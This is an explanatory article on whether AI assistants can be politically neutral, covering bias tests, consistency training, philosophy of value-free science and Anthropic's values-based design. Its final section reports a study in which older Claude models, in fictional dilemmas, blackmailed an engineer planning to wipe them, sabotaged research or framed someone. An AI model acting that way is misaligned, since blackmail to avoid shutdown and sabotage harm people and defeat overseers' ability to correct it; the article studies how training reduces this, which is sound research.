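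Brookings objects that the order defines ideological bias very broadly, to include concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. If a federal employee asked the earlier question about diversity targets, a fair summary would have to mention unconscious bias, because people who defend targets often argue that it holds women back. On a sensible reading, the order allows the model to report this as the defenders' argument but not to assert it as its own. But a vendor afraid of losing a contract might prefer the model to leave it out, and the neutrality rule would then have made the summary lopsided.

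There was little sign in late 2025 that political pressure had changed the political leanings of mainstream chatbots. Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes and compared the results with earlier ones. Of the five mainstream chatbots, only xAI's Grok had shifted noticeably to the right, and only on one quiz. Both quizzes were forced-choice, though, so they are weaker evidence of how the chatbots ordinarily answer.

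### Maximum equal approval

A developer can't tell from a list of forbidden biases which of two balanced-looking summaries is better. Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a rule called *maximum equal approval*. The developer asks people on each side of a contested question whether an answer fairly includes their view, among others. Of the answers that both sides approve at the same rate, the developer chooses the one with the highest rate.

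Suppose the handbook company tests three summaries of the argument about diversity targets. Among supporters of the targets, 80 per cent approve of the first summary, but only 50 per cent of critics do. The second gets 60 per cent approval from each group, and the third gets 40 per cent. The first has the highest average, at 65 per cent, but the rule excludes it because the two groups approve at different rates. The second wins because its approval rate is higher than the third's.

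The survey question asks people only whether the summary represents them fairly, not whether they agree with it or would have written it that way. Stray adapted the idea from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which aims for articles in which all the main participants in a dispute can recognise their own views. Stray bases the rule on the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, not on an assumption that the views are equally good, and doesn't object if a reader changes sides after seeing arguments that both sides consider fairly put.

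But requiring equal approval can produce odd results. If nobody had written the second summary, the company would have to choose between 80/50 and 40/40. Under the strict rule it would choose 40/40, even though both groups approve more of the other summary. Under a rule that maximised the approval of the less satisfied group, it would choose 80/50, since 50 is more than 40. Stray's description of the goal as "the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously" would fit that rule as well. The company could probably avoid the dilemma by improving the critics' half of the first summary, and it would need some tolerance anyway, because a survey of 400 people on each side can't reliably distinguish 60 per cent from 57.

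On the most heated questions, even the best answer may please few people. Stray repeatedly asked a small Llama model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide, until it had produced one answer leaning each way and one that gave the arguments for both sides. Stray thinks the last is probably the right default, but that perhaps only 20 per cent of each side would approve of even the best possible answer. Partisans tend to see careful, balanced coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect.

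Someone also has to decide who the sides are. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and is unsure whether an assistant should ever present the case for a flat earth. At the handbook company, some employees might think the targets are too weak or should cover ethnicity as well as sex. The second summary would no longer have equal approval if only 20 per cent of this group approved of it, and the company would have to start again.

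No company can run a survey before every answer, so Stray (2025), in *Politically Neutral AI*, proposes surveying people about many versions of answers to roughly 20 questions in American politics and training a model on the results. The model would then answer questions outside the training set. A further round would measure users' opinions before and after they read its answers, to see whether those who change their minds move towards the better arguments.

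### How developers test for even-handedness

OpenAI's test has about 500 prompts and words each topic in five ways, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. The charged prompts on diversity targets might be "Why is this company still dragging its feet on women?" and "Why does this company discriminate against men?" A model that isn't swayed by the wording will give both people the same facts. An article on the test, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, reports that the company wants to stop the model from acting as if it had political opinions of its own, amplifying a user's emotional language or covering a contested topic from one side. The article criticizes OpenAI for never defining bias, and Brookings criticizes the company for giving outsiders no way to reproduce the test and little detail on how it wrote the prompts.

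Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one for an essay in favour of diversity targets and one for an essay against them. It measures *even-handedness*, meaning whether the model responds to both requests with equal quality and willingness. It measures refusals and hedging separately, because a model that refused both essays would be even-handed but unhelpful. Anthropic has published its dataset, so others can run the test.

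*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that most leading models do well on paired-request tests. GPT-5.5 scored 90 per cent, but only 38 per cent on the paper's own measure of whether a model's tone and framing stay the same when the political side changes. When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms and blamed the religion and its institutions for them. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered some narrower criticisms, which it attributed mostly to particular governments, movements and interpretations. Either answer might seem reasonable on its own. Some models also pass paired-request tests and still steer the advice they give.

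### Different tests, different pictures

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* tested several chatbots on political questions and recorded whether each answer gave the left's arguments, the right's or both. GPT-5.5 gave only the left's arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and both sides' in 16.7 per cent. The newspaper had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level.

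A later replication got similar results with the same instructions and then relaxed them. Without the word limit, the share of left-only answers from GPT-5.5 fell to 62 per cent, and without any of the instructions to 34 per cent. Some questions were poor tests of balance. One asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and most Republicans would reject the answer that the *Post* labelled right-wing. The replication then kept only questions on which at least 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. On these, 15.8 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers were left-only and 81.1 per cent gave both sides. The left-only share for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 43.3 per cent in the *Post*'s test to zero.

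The replication also scored the answers more strictly, counting any sign of preference even in answers that gave both sides. By this standard, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers to the same questions leaned at least somewhat to the left, compared with 29.5 per cent of Claude's. GPT-5.5 was fairly good at one part of the developers' policy, describing both sides, but much worse at the other, keeping its preference out of the description. The stricter score may be somewhat too high, because AI models did the scoring and some questions were themselves slanted. One asked whether government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail", and few conservatives would say they oppose academic freedom.

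The 30-word limit isn't wholly artificial either, since search summaries and voice assistants often give very short answers. People who use them may get responses closer to those the *Post* found.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, studied writing tasks instead of questions, ahead of Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from three websites that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 tasks, such as writing a speech or a social media caption, and worded each request three ways: neutrally, with the proposal as "a good idea", and with it as "a bad idea". Six models produced 148,302 responses, of which 146,350 were usable. Another AI model labelled each text as a refusal or on a five-point scale from wholly for the proposal to wholly against.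 People had not yet finished checking a sample of these labels.

The models differed most when the request was neutral. OpenAI's model wrote mainly balanced or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 issues, while Grok 4.3 did so on only nine and wrote mainly one-sided supportive texts on 50. Supportive texts backed the proposal as worded, which could come from the left or the right. But a request counted as neutral could be worded like "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro", and anyone who sends that presumably wants arguments for the euro, so Grok may just have done the task more often.

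To compare positions, Bruinsma and colleagues gave each text a value from +2 (wholly in favour) to −2 (wholly against). On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against. The average is (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) ÷ 74, or about −0.46, compared with +0.83 for the other five models. An average near zero is harder to interpret, because texts for and against can cancel each other out.

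The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The distance measure also favours parties with mild positions. The researchers coded each party as +2, +1, −1 or −2 on every issue, never 0. A model that was perfectly balanced on every issue would therefore be 1 point away from a party that always agreed or disagreed mildly, and 2 points away from one that always agreed or disagreed completely, whatever their politics.

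The results were better on willingness to write for either side. The models argued against a proposal 97 to 99 per cent of the time when the request called it a bad idea, and for it 83 to 93 per cent of the time when the request called it a good idea. They refused fewer than one request in a hundred.

### A flowchart for judging neutrality

In October 2026, Goldfarb and colleagues published a flowchart that sorts requests by type, drawing on their experts' answers. It deals with the difficulty over the euro essay by passing a one-sided essay if the user asked for one. If the user asks "Should Sweden adopt the euro?", the model must present both cases without steering the user towards either. If a question contains a false or loaded premise, the model must correct it without going too far the other way. An answer fails if it begins by calling the issue complicated and then argues for one side.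 Each rule comes with examples of answers that pass and fail, and the result is a yes-or-no verdict on "approximate neutrality". The wording is deliberately modest. Jillian Fisher, who worked on the flowchart, and other colleagues had earlier argued that complete neutrality is impossible.

An AI judge that used the flowchart matched the experts' final verdicts well on about 160 answers it had not seen. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of true cases it found, was 0.86 out of 1. It scored 0.79 on the direction of a lean, which the flowchart so far describes only as left or right in the American sense. When the experts disagreed, a senior expert decided the label, or a majority vote did in the hardest cases. The judge learned to reproduce those decisions, and Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that an equally qualified panel might have made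 different ones.

### Training a model to be consistent

A developer can also use such judgments as rewards in training. Phan and colleagues did this in May 2026 with two measures. *Sentiment consistency* is high when a model applies the same tone, framing and standards of proof to both sides. *Helpfulness consistency* is high when it gives direct and substantial help with each request. A model can easily do well on one and badly on the other. One that hedges everything will sound equally cautious about socialism and capitalism but help nobody, while one that writes whatever propaganda the request invites will be very helpful but slanted each time.

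The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely. Training used about 500 prompts for each measure, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers. For helpfulness, the reward rose with the score. For sentiment, Gemini first wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic as reference points. It then placed the model's answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5, and the reward was highest at 3, the midpoint.

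A model could reach the midpoint by saying almost nothing, so the training also rewarded each answer on these prompts for helpfulness and multiplied that reward by the one for balance. Suppose both rewards run from 0 to 1. An empty but perfectly balanced answer gets 1 for balance and 0 for helpfulness, and a decent answer gets 0.5 for each. If the training added the rewards, both answers would get 1. Multiplying them gives the empty answer 0 and the decent one 0.25.

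The trained model outperformed every leading model that Phan and colleagues tested. They used a different model, GPT-5.5, to judge the results in the first two columns below. The last column shows results on Anthropic's paired requests, which were not part of the training. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Anthropic's paired requests |
|---|---|---|---|
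| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9 | 51.6 | 82 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5 | 95.1 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 | 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 | 82 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 53 |

Written instructions worked less well. When Phan and colleagues tested the passage on even-handedness from Anthropic's public system prompt, sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness fell by about as much.

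The results are strong evidence that about a thousand prompts can make a model much more consistent when people ask it to argue for or against something in American politics. They are weaker evidence about other countries or long conversations, which the study didn't cover. It is also doubtful whether the same rewards suit the employee's question, "Are our diversity targets fair?" The judges give low marks to answers that set out both sides without reaching a conclusion. That makes sense when someone has asked for a criticism of capitalism, but the flowchart would call for such an answer to the employee. A developer who used these rewards on every kind of request could end up training the model to give verdicts. Sorting the requests first, as Goldfarb and colleagues do, would avoid this.

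The training also depends on the reference answers. If Gemini's left-leaning answer on a topic is mild and its right-leaning one is extreme, the midpoint will fall to the right of centre, and the model will learn to treat that as balance. Phan and colleagues checked for this when they chose Gemini to write the answers, but they haven't tested references written by people.

Although the researchers had trained the model only on how it wrote about the two sides, its choices also became more centrist when they made it choose between policy proposals. They note that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily what most people would agree on, and suggest that developers might instead aim for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected people who deliberate and then recommend a policy. An assembly might well firmly favor one side on diversity targets.

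## The case that no assistant can be neutral

Before a developer can train an assistant to be balanced, someone has to choose what counts as balance. Phan and colleagues used the midpoint between two answers written by Gemini, and Stray would use the approval of groups that the developer picks. Critics of neutrality think such choices are unavoidable and that each one favors a side. If they are right, no one can build an assistant without views. Their three arguments concern how developers sort questions, how an assistant selects and words the facts in its answers, and how much evidence a factual claim needs.

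### Deciding which questions are contested

A developer who wants an assistant to hold back on contested questions has to say which questions are contested. Timoneda points out that anyone who writes rules for political answers is deciding which questions have a right answer, whose views deserve a hearing, and how to treat a user who disagrees.

Teachers face the same problem, and philosophers of education have looked for a test of which questions to treat as open. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because a few people deny that the Holocaust happened. *When to Teach for Belief* (Tillson, 2017) discusses several alternatives. Under Michael Hand's *epistemic criterion*, teachers should teach a claim as true if people know it to be true. If nobody knows, but the claim has enough support to be a live option, they should present it as possibly true and not try to persuade anyone. Another test,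 for moral and political questions, is whether the community agrees on the answer, as it does that slavery is wrong. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy would sometimes decide by whether a question is a live political dispute.

These tests give different results. The human causes of climate change are settled under the epistemic criterion but open under a political test wherever parties still dispute them. Community agreement settles that slavery is wrong, but the epistemic criterion does so only if people can have moral knowledge, which some philosophers deny. A community test would let the handbook assistant call the diversity targets fair if nine in ten employees support them, provided the community is the company and not the whole country.

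Tillson rejects Hand's main arguments for the epistemic criterion but keeps it for "momentous" propositions, those where a false belief would do serious harm. Hand defended the original version again in *Revisited* (2025). Tillson's version is attractive for an assistant that gives medical or legal information, but someone has to judge which harms are serious.

A developer has to draw a line between contested and uncontested questions, and some people will object to where it falls. That doesn't make the line arbitrary, because some questions, such as when the holiday year starts, are uncontested by any plausible test. A developer also needs much less of a theory of what is contested for a narrow assistant than for a general one, since they can list the subjects the assistant's job requires, such as leave and expenses, and send everything else to a person. A staff handbook that contains diversity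 targets reflects a position on diversity, but an assistant can quote the targets without endorsing them.

### Choosing facts and words

Even when everyone agrees on how to classify a question, an answer can include only a few of the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes Philip Kitcher's argument that most truths, such as the total number of offsides in a minor football competition, interest nobody. Scientists look for truths that matter to people's goals, so their search depends on values. An assistant that summarises the argument over targets also has to decide what matters, and it can mislead by what it emphasises without stating anything false. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down their own makers' controversies in particular.

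Word choice causes similar trouble. Philosophers call a concept *thick* if it both describes and evaluates. Calling a technology "dangerous", for instance, describes what it might do and judges that outcome to be bad. John Dupré argues that scientists can often replace such terms with neutral ones, but only by losing what made the subject important to people. The handbook assistant could replace "discrimination" with "a difference in treatment by sex". Both sides might accept that as accurate, but it leaves out whether the difference was wrong, which an employee may want to know.

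This argument is strongest for open-ended requests, such as one for a page on "the diversity debate", and weakest when the employee has already chosen the fact to look up. It also doesn't show that selection must favour one side. Including a fact because both sides consider it important is a value judgment, but it favours neither.

### Rudner on how much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner's 1953 argument about scientists implies that even an assistant that says only whether claims are true must make ethical judgments. The philosopher's argument, quoted in Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), starts from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on "the importance, in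 the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake". Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as scientists, and not only in their private lives or as citizens.

Rudner's examples came from quality control. An inspector might accept a batch of roller-skate ball bearings and reject a batch of polio vaccine, even if both were equally likely to be good, because a mistake about the vaccine would be much worse.

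To illustrate with invented numbers, let passing a good batch be worth 1, withholding a batch be worth 0, and passing a bad batch be worth −*L*. If *p* is the probability that the batch is good, passing it has an expected value of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If *L* is 9 for the bearings and 999 for the vaccine, the inspector should pass the bearings if *p* exceeds 0.9, but the vaccine only if *p* exceeds 0.999.

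These thresholds determine how much testing to demand. Suppose the inspector starts at even odds, a good batch has no faulty items, and a bad one has one in ten. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the batch is good is 1/(1 + 0.9ⁿ). This probability passes 0.9 after 21 clean tests and 0.999 after 66. After 40 clean tests on each product, it is about 0.985, so the inspector should call the bearings safe and keep testing the vaccine. A person had to choose the 9 and the 999 behind these thresholds, because the tests only determine the probability.

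Developers set thresholds of this kind too, sometimes without meaning to. Timoneda notes that models learn to guess because evaluations reward a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty. A test that gives zero marks for both a wrong answer and a blank in effect sets *L* at 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making.

### Jeffrey's reply and the answers to it

Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. The statement "This vaccine is free from active polio virus" leaves open who will receive the vaccine. A doctor inoculating children needs a higher probability that it is true than a vet inoculating pet monkeys, so no single verdict suits both. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for the vet. The scientist should instead report the probability, such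 as 0.985, and let the doctor and the vet decide. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI similarly returns probabilities and leaves the decisions to others.

Rudner had anticipated this and objected that determining that the probability is 0.985 already means accepting a hypothesis about the probability. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view, and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his account doesn't resemble ordinary science, since books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

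A more practical answer came from Heather Douglas, who argued that values enter before researchers have a probability to report. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, her main case was research on whether dioxin, a toxic chemical, causes cancer in rats. Experts had to classify tissue samples as benign or cancerous, and they often disagreed. Researchers then had to estimate the effect of realistic low doses from experiments with high doses. At both steps, how cautious to be depended on how bad it would be to underestimate the danger. Suppose 10 samples in 100 are clearly cancerous and 6 are borderline. A researcher who most fears missing a cancer would count 16 as cancerous, while one who most fears a false alarm would count 10. Each can then calculate a probability correctly and leave the decision to others, but that probability already depends on which error the researcher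 considered worse.

Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues that science shouldn't even aim to be free of values. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientists who advise governments can't avoid value judgments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. An assistant is often in that position, since most users want a sentence and not a probability distribution.

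Isaac Levi, like Jeffrey, defended value neutrality against Rudner, but he argued that people who join a profession adopt its standards, such as rejecting a hypothesis when a statistical test falls below the 5 per cent level, which leaves no room for personal ethics. The values are then built into the convention. A developer could similarly require the same standard of proof for claims that help the left and claims that help the right. The standard wouldn't be value-free, but it would stop the model from applying a stricter one to the side it disfavours.

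Rudner's argument applies more widely than the other two because it covers factual answers, but it is a weaker objection to neutrality than to value freedom. Supporters and critics of diversity targets can agree that a contaminated vaccine is worse than a faulty skate, so an assistant that relies on that judgment doesn't side with either. The argument becomes a problem for neutrality when the two sides disagree about which error is worse. Suppose an employee asks whether managers passed over qualified women last year, and the records suggest a 70 per cent chance that they did. Someone who most fears overlooking discrimination will want the assistant to say yes, while someone who most fears a false accusation will not. Reporting the 70 per cent helps, but that figure still depends on someone's decision about who counted as qualified.

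### Raz on helping and hindering

Whether these choices make an assistant partisan also depends on what neutrality is. The best-known philosophical account, in Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is about states and the ways of life their citizens pursue. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) quotes and defends it. Raz described people as showing *principled neutrality*, or neutrality in the full sense, only if they could affect how the parties fare, help or hinder them equally, and do so because the effect is equal. If they help equally for some other reason, they show only *by-product neutrality*.

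Neutrality, in the sense of helping both sides equally or not at all, can be unfair. Raz takes an example from Alan Montefiore in which two children ask their father to intervene in a quarrel. The father knows that the older, stronger child will win if he stays out of it or helps both equally, so the younger child will find either course a strange sort of neutrality. Critics of a company's targets could make the same complaint about an assistant that never discusses them, because the targets stay in force.

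Raz also argued that there may be no fact about which course is neutral. His example was Uruguay, which had no relations with either side in the war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose it could have supplied a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay had to start supplying it to be neutral. On the ordinary understanding, starting to supply one side during the war would have broken its neutrality. The answer depends on the baseline, and Raz saw no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the parties' reasonable expectations provide a baseline, but Iwasa objects that expectations vary with people's assumptions. Sadurski's reply seems stronger for a narrow assistant than for a country in Uruguay's position, because the company can tell staff in advance what the tool will and won't do.

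Raz wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", but Iwasa reads him as denying that a state can even approximate it. Raz's remark and Iwasa's reading are compatible if degrees of neutrality can be judged only against a chosen baseline. A company that chooses to compare how its assistant treats requests from each side can say that one version is more neutral than another, but someone using a different baseline might rank the versions in the opposite order.

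Iwasa adds a numerical example. If one person wants −4 units of something and another wants 6, a state can supply 1, which is equally far from both. If a third person wants 1, no amount is equally far from all three. The state could get closer to equal treatment by supplying 1,000, which disappoints everyone almost equally. An assistant that refuses every political question is neutral in much the same way.

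Raz's distinction between comprehensive and narrow neutrality is more useful to a designer. *Comprehensive neutrality* covers everything relevant to a conflict. *Narrow neutrality* covers only what the parties want because of the conflict, so a country that keeps selling food to one side can be narrowly neutral, but one that sells it weapons can't. Raz thought narrow neutrality inadequate for a state, because the pursuit of a good life involves everything a person does. Iwasa doubts that a state could achieve even narrow neutrality, mainly because it has to divide limited goods among many people. Neither objection applies strongly to the handbook assistant, because a dispute about targets involves only part of a person's life, and explaining the expenses policy to one employee doesn't reduce the help available to others.

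### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, starts from Raz's remark about degrees. It argues on theoretical grounds that neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance, that moderate views are also a political position, and that inaction helps the stronger side. It adds that no one can fully establish a decision-maker's intentions or predict all the consequences. On the technical side, people with biases produce the training data and rate the answers. Because models generate text partly at random, one that is neutral on average can still lean in a particular answer. Even models trained on balanced data can drift to one side.

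The point about moderate views is an objection to an assistant that recommends a compromise, but not to the kind most developers want, which describes both positions and recommends nothing.

Fisher and colleagues also doubt that full neutrality is always desirable. Many users prefer a model that expresses opinions, especially ones they share. Companies have free speech rights. Presenting every view can overwhelm readers, and can spread misinformation when one side's sources are worse. But neutrality also respects people's autonomy and allows for the possibility that the developer is wrong. The paper therefore proposes eight partial substitutes, at the level of single answers, whole systems and the wider market. This section applies them to the employee's question about targets.

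| Level | Technique | What the employee gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | No answer | May withhold information people need, such as their rights |
| Answer | Avoidance | A related fact, such as the current target | Can confuse, or seem to endorse the current figure |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views | Long, and somebody must define "reasonable" |
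| Answer | Output transparency | A one-sided answer, labelled as such | The label may not stop it from influencing people |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The same answer as everyone else | No tailoring to the person |
| System | Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the employee's politics | Reinforces existing opinions |
| System | System transparency | An account of the assistant's known leanings | The leanings remain |
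| Market | Neutrality through diversity | A choice of assistants with different leanings | Contradictory answers and unequal access |

Uniform and reflective neutrality are opposites, and reflective neutrality is close to deliberate sycophancy. Both can pass as approximations of neutrality, which supports Raz's worry about baselines. Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. Uniform neutrality does well on four and fails only on user control, while each of the others does well on three. To make system transparency practical, they suggest a "political nutrition label" listing a model's leanings and their likely sources, with separate versions for different countries.

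The group then tested which answer-level techniques ten models used, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1. Developers have since replaced all four, so the results are mainly of historical interest. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3 per cent of the time. R1 took a side without saying so in about 21 per cent of its answers and Llama in about 8 per cent. According to Stanford HAI's summary for policymakers, *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), the open-source models were more biased overall and more likely to engage with harmful requests. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, which is a reason for caution about its own high score. Two people checked 15 outputs from each set of questions, with 75 per cent agreement.

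The test also shows how hard it is to decide what is contested. The researchers wrote 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, turned them into opinion questions and decided that a model should answer these directly. Claude gave several perspectives on 68.8 per cent of them and avoided another 16.7 per cent, which the researchers treated as excessive caution. Someone who thought the scope of a right was open to reasonable dispute would have scored many of these answers as correct. Fisher and colleagues call their choice of desired answers subjective.

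### Neutral enough for a particular job

These arguments rule out perfect neutrality for both narrow and general assistants. They don't establish how far any particular assistant falls short, or whether the shortfall matters for its job. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the purpose of neutrality is to let people on both sides trust the same source. Its practical test is maximum equal approval, meaning that both sides approve of an answer equally and as much as possible. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 divisive issues. When an answer gave one short paragraph from each side, approval differed between the sides by less than 5 per cent on average. Approval of these answers was less than 10 per cent lower than people's approval of answers written entirely from their own side.

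Somebody had chosen the issues, arguments and wording for those answers, yet people on opposing sides approved of them at similar rates. This is good evidence that an assistant can make these unavoidable choices and keep the trust of both sides, at least among Americans reading single answers. It is weaker evidence that the choices don't influence readers, who may approve of an answer that shifts their opinion without their noticing.

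For questions about leave and expenses, the handbook assistant can probably come close enough to neutral. Its sources are the company's own rules, and staff who disagree about diversity mostly still want accurate answers from it. Ranking applicants for the team leader's post neutrally is much harder. The assistant would have to weigh the harm of rejecting a good candidate because of a career gap against the harm of appointing a weaker one. This is Rudner's *L* again, and here the staff disagree about its value. The company could have the human resources department set and publish the figure, so that employees would know whose judgment the ranking reflects.

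## The case for giving an assistant values of its own

If an assistant has to reflect somebody's judgment, its developer could try to give it good values instead of trying to keep values out. Anthropic does this with Claude. A *value* here is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, such as telling the truth. As with "view", using the word doesn't imply that the assistant has experiences. An assistant can value honesty and fairness without telling the employee whether diversity targets are fair. Anthropic wants such values to guide Claude where no instruction fits, and thinks an AI without them could be more dangerous.

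### Three premises about an AI that only conforms

In its constitution, Anthropic considers the alternative of training an AI to care only about conforming to an outside source, such as a company or a document. If asked to help with a biological weapon, this AI would refuse because the document prohibited it, rather than because it cared about the harm the weapon could do. Anthropic grants that such an AI is less likely to resist human control on the basis of its own values, and that it may fit better into roles that limit its freedom. But Anthropic is wary of the design for three reasons.

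One argument for giving an assistant values of its own is that conformity can fail, and an AI that only conforms to a document of rules has nothing else to restrain it. Someone might convince it that the document no longer applies, whereas an AI that also cared about the victims would still have a reason to refuse. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model to refuse harmful requests equally often, one by citing the rules and the other by explaining the harm, and then telling both that the company had withdrawn the rules. If the argument is right, the first copy should then comply more often than the second.

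Anthropic also worries that training for obedience and indifference would affect behaviour that nobody meant to change. A model that learns to ignore the reasons behind its instructions might also learn to ignore a user's distress. Researchers could test this by rewarding one copy of a model for obedience on one kind of task, teaching another copy the same tasks with explanations, and then comparing their honesty and concern for users on unrelated tasks.

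The last premise is that people have long experience of human-like minds and very little of alien ones, so it is risky to build a mind less like ours than necessary. This premise is weak for software in general. Google Maps is nothing like a person, but drivers predict it well because it does so little. The premise matters more for a system that can do almost anything. Researchers could test it by asking people to predict how each copy would behave in a hundred unfamiliar situations and comparing how accurate the predictions were.

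Some current models seem too obedient. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models were reluctant to help people evade authoritarian directives, and deferred too much to authority regardless of its source or content. But developers had also trained many such models to have values, so the result doesn't show which kind of training is safer.

Anthropic's design is a compromise: it gives Claude values of its own but ranks safety, meaning that Claude doesn't undermine human oversight, above ethics, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The constitution treats the two as insurance for each other. If the values turn out badly, people can still correct the model, and if the model stops accepting correction, good values should limit the damage. If each kind of training failed one time in ten and the failures were independent, both would fail only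 one time in a hundred. The failures probably aren't independent, though, since Anthropic instils both with much the same methods.

### Having values without announcing opinions

In the same constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to volunteer political opinions and compares its position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. A good judge still has values, and litigants trust a judge who stays silent about abortion partly because they trust the judge to be honest.

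The handbook assistant could work the same way. Honesty would require it to tell the employee if the targets had made no difference to promotions, even if the company would prefer her not to know. Fairness would require it to describe the critics' case as well as the defenders'. It could do both without taking a side. Anthropic's even-handedness test checks this kind of fairness by comparing answers to requests from opposing sides.

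There is some evidence that a developer can give a model values without giving it strong political views, at least when those views are measured by making the model choose a side. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) put 220 contested questions to six models. When a user mentioned a leaning and asked for help thinking a question through, Claude Sonnet 5 reached no verdict in about 88 per cent of its replies on public policy. When the researchers made it choose a side, it took a strong position on only 4 per cent of the policy questions.

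The separation is much less complete in personal ethics. All six models pushed their own side more than four times harder on moral dilemmas than on policy. One dilemma was whether to report systematic fraud despite a confidentiality agreement, which an employee might well ask about. It is also hard to teach a value without teaching some views. A developer who wants an assistant to care about fairness has to show it examples of fair decisions, and if several of them excuse a career gap, the assistant will learn a view about career gaps.

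### What happened when Anthropic taught reasons

The argument for giving an assistant values assumes that developers can instil them and that they will hold in situations the training didn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models that sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI reads company emails and learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and is also having an affair. It can blackmail him or do nothing. The other two dilemmas offered the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmful action 22 per cent of the time, averaged over all three.

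The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept only the transcripts in which the AI behaved well, and trained the model on those. The rate fell only to 15 per cent. Next they had the AI write its responses with extra instructions about ethics, then deleted those instructions before training. These responses more often explained why the bad option was wrong, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

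In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asked the assistant what to do. Claude drafted the advice and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
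|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% or less |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | not stated | 19% |

The advice worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. Nearly all the benefit depended on the rewrite.

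The more important comparison came from a separate automated audit for many kinds of misconduct. The models trained on test-like dilemmas did well on the test but no better than before on the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. A developer who relied on the test could have wrongly concluded that the first method had improved the model's behaviour in general.

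Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. With a large enough mixture of the two, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the improvement lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning.

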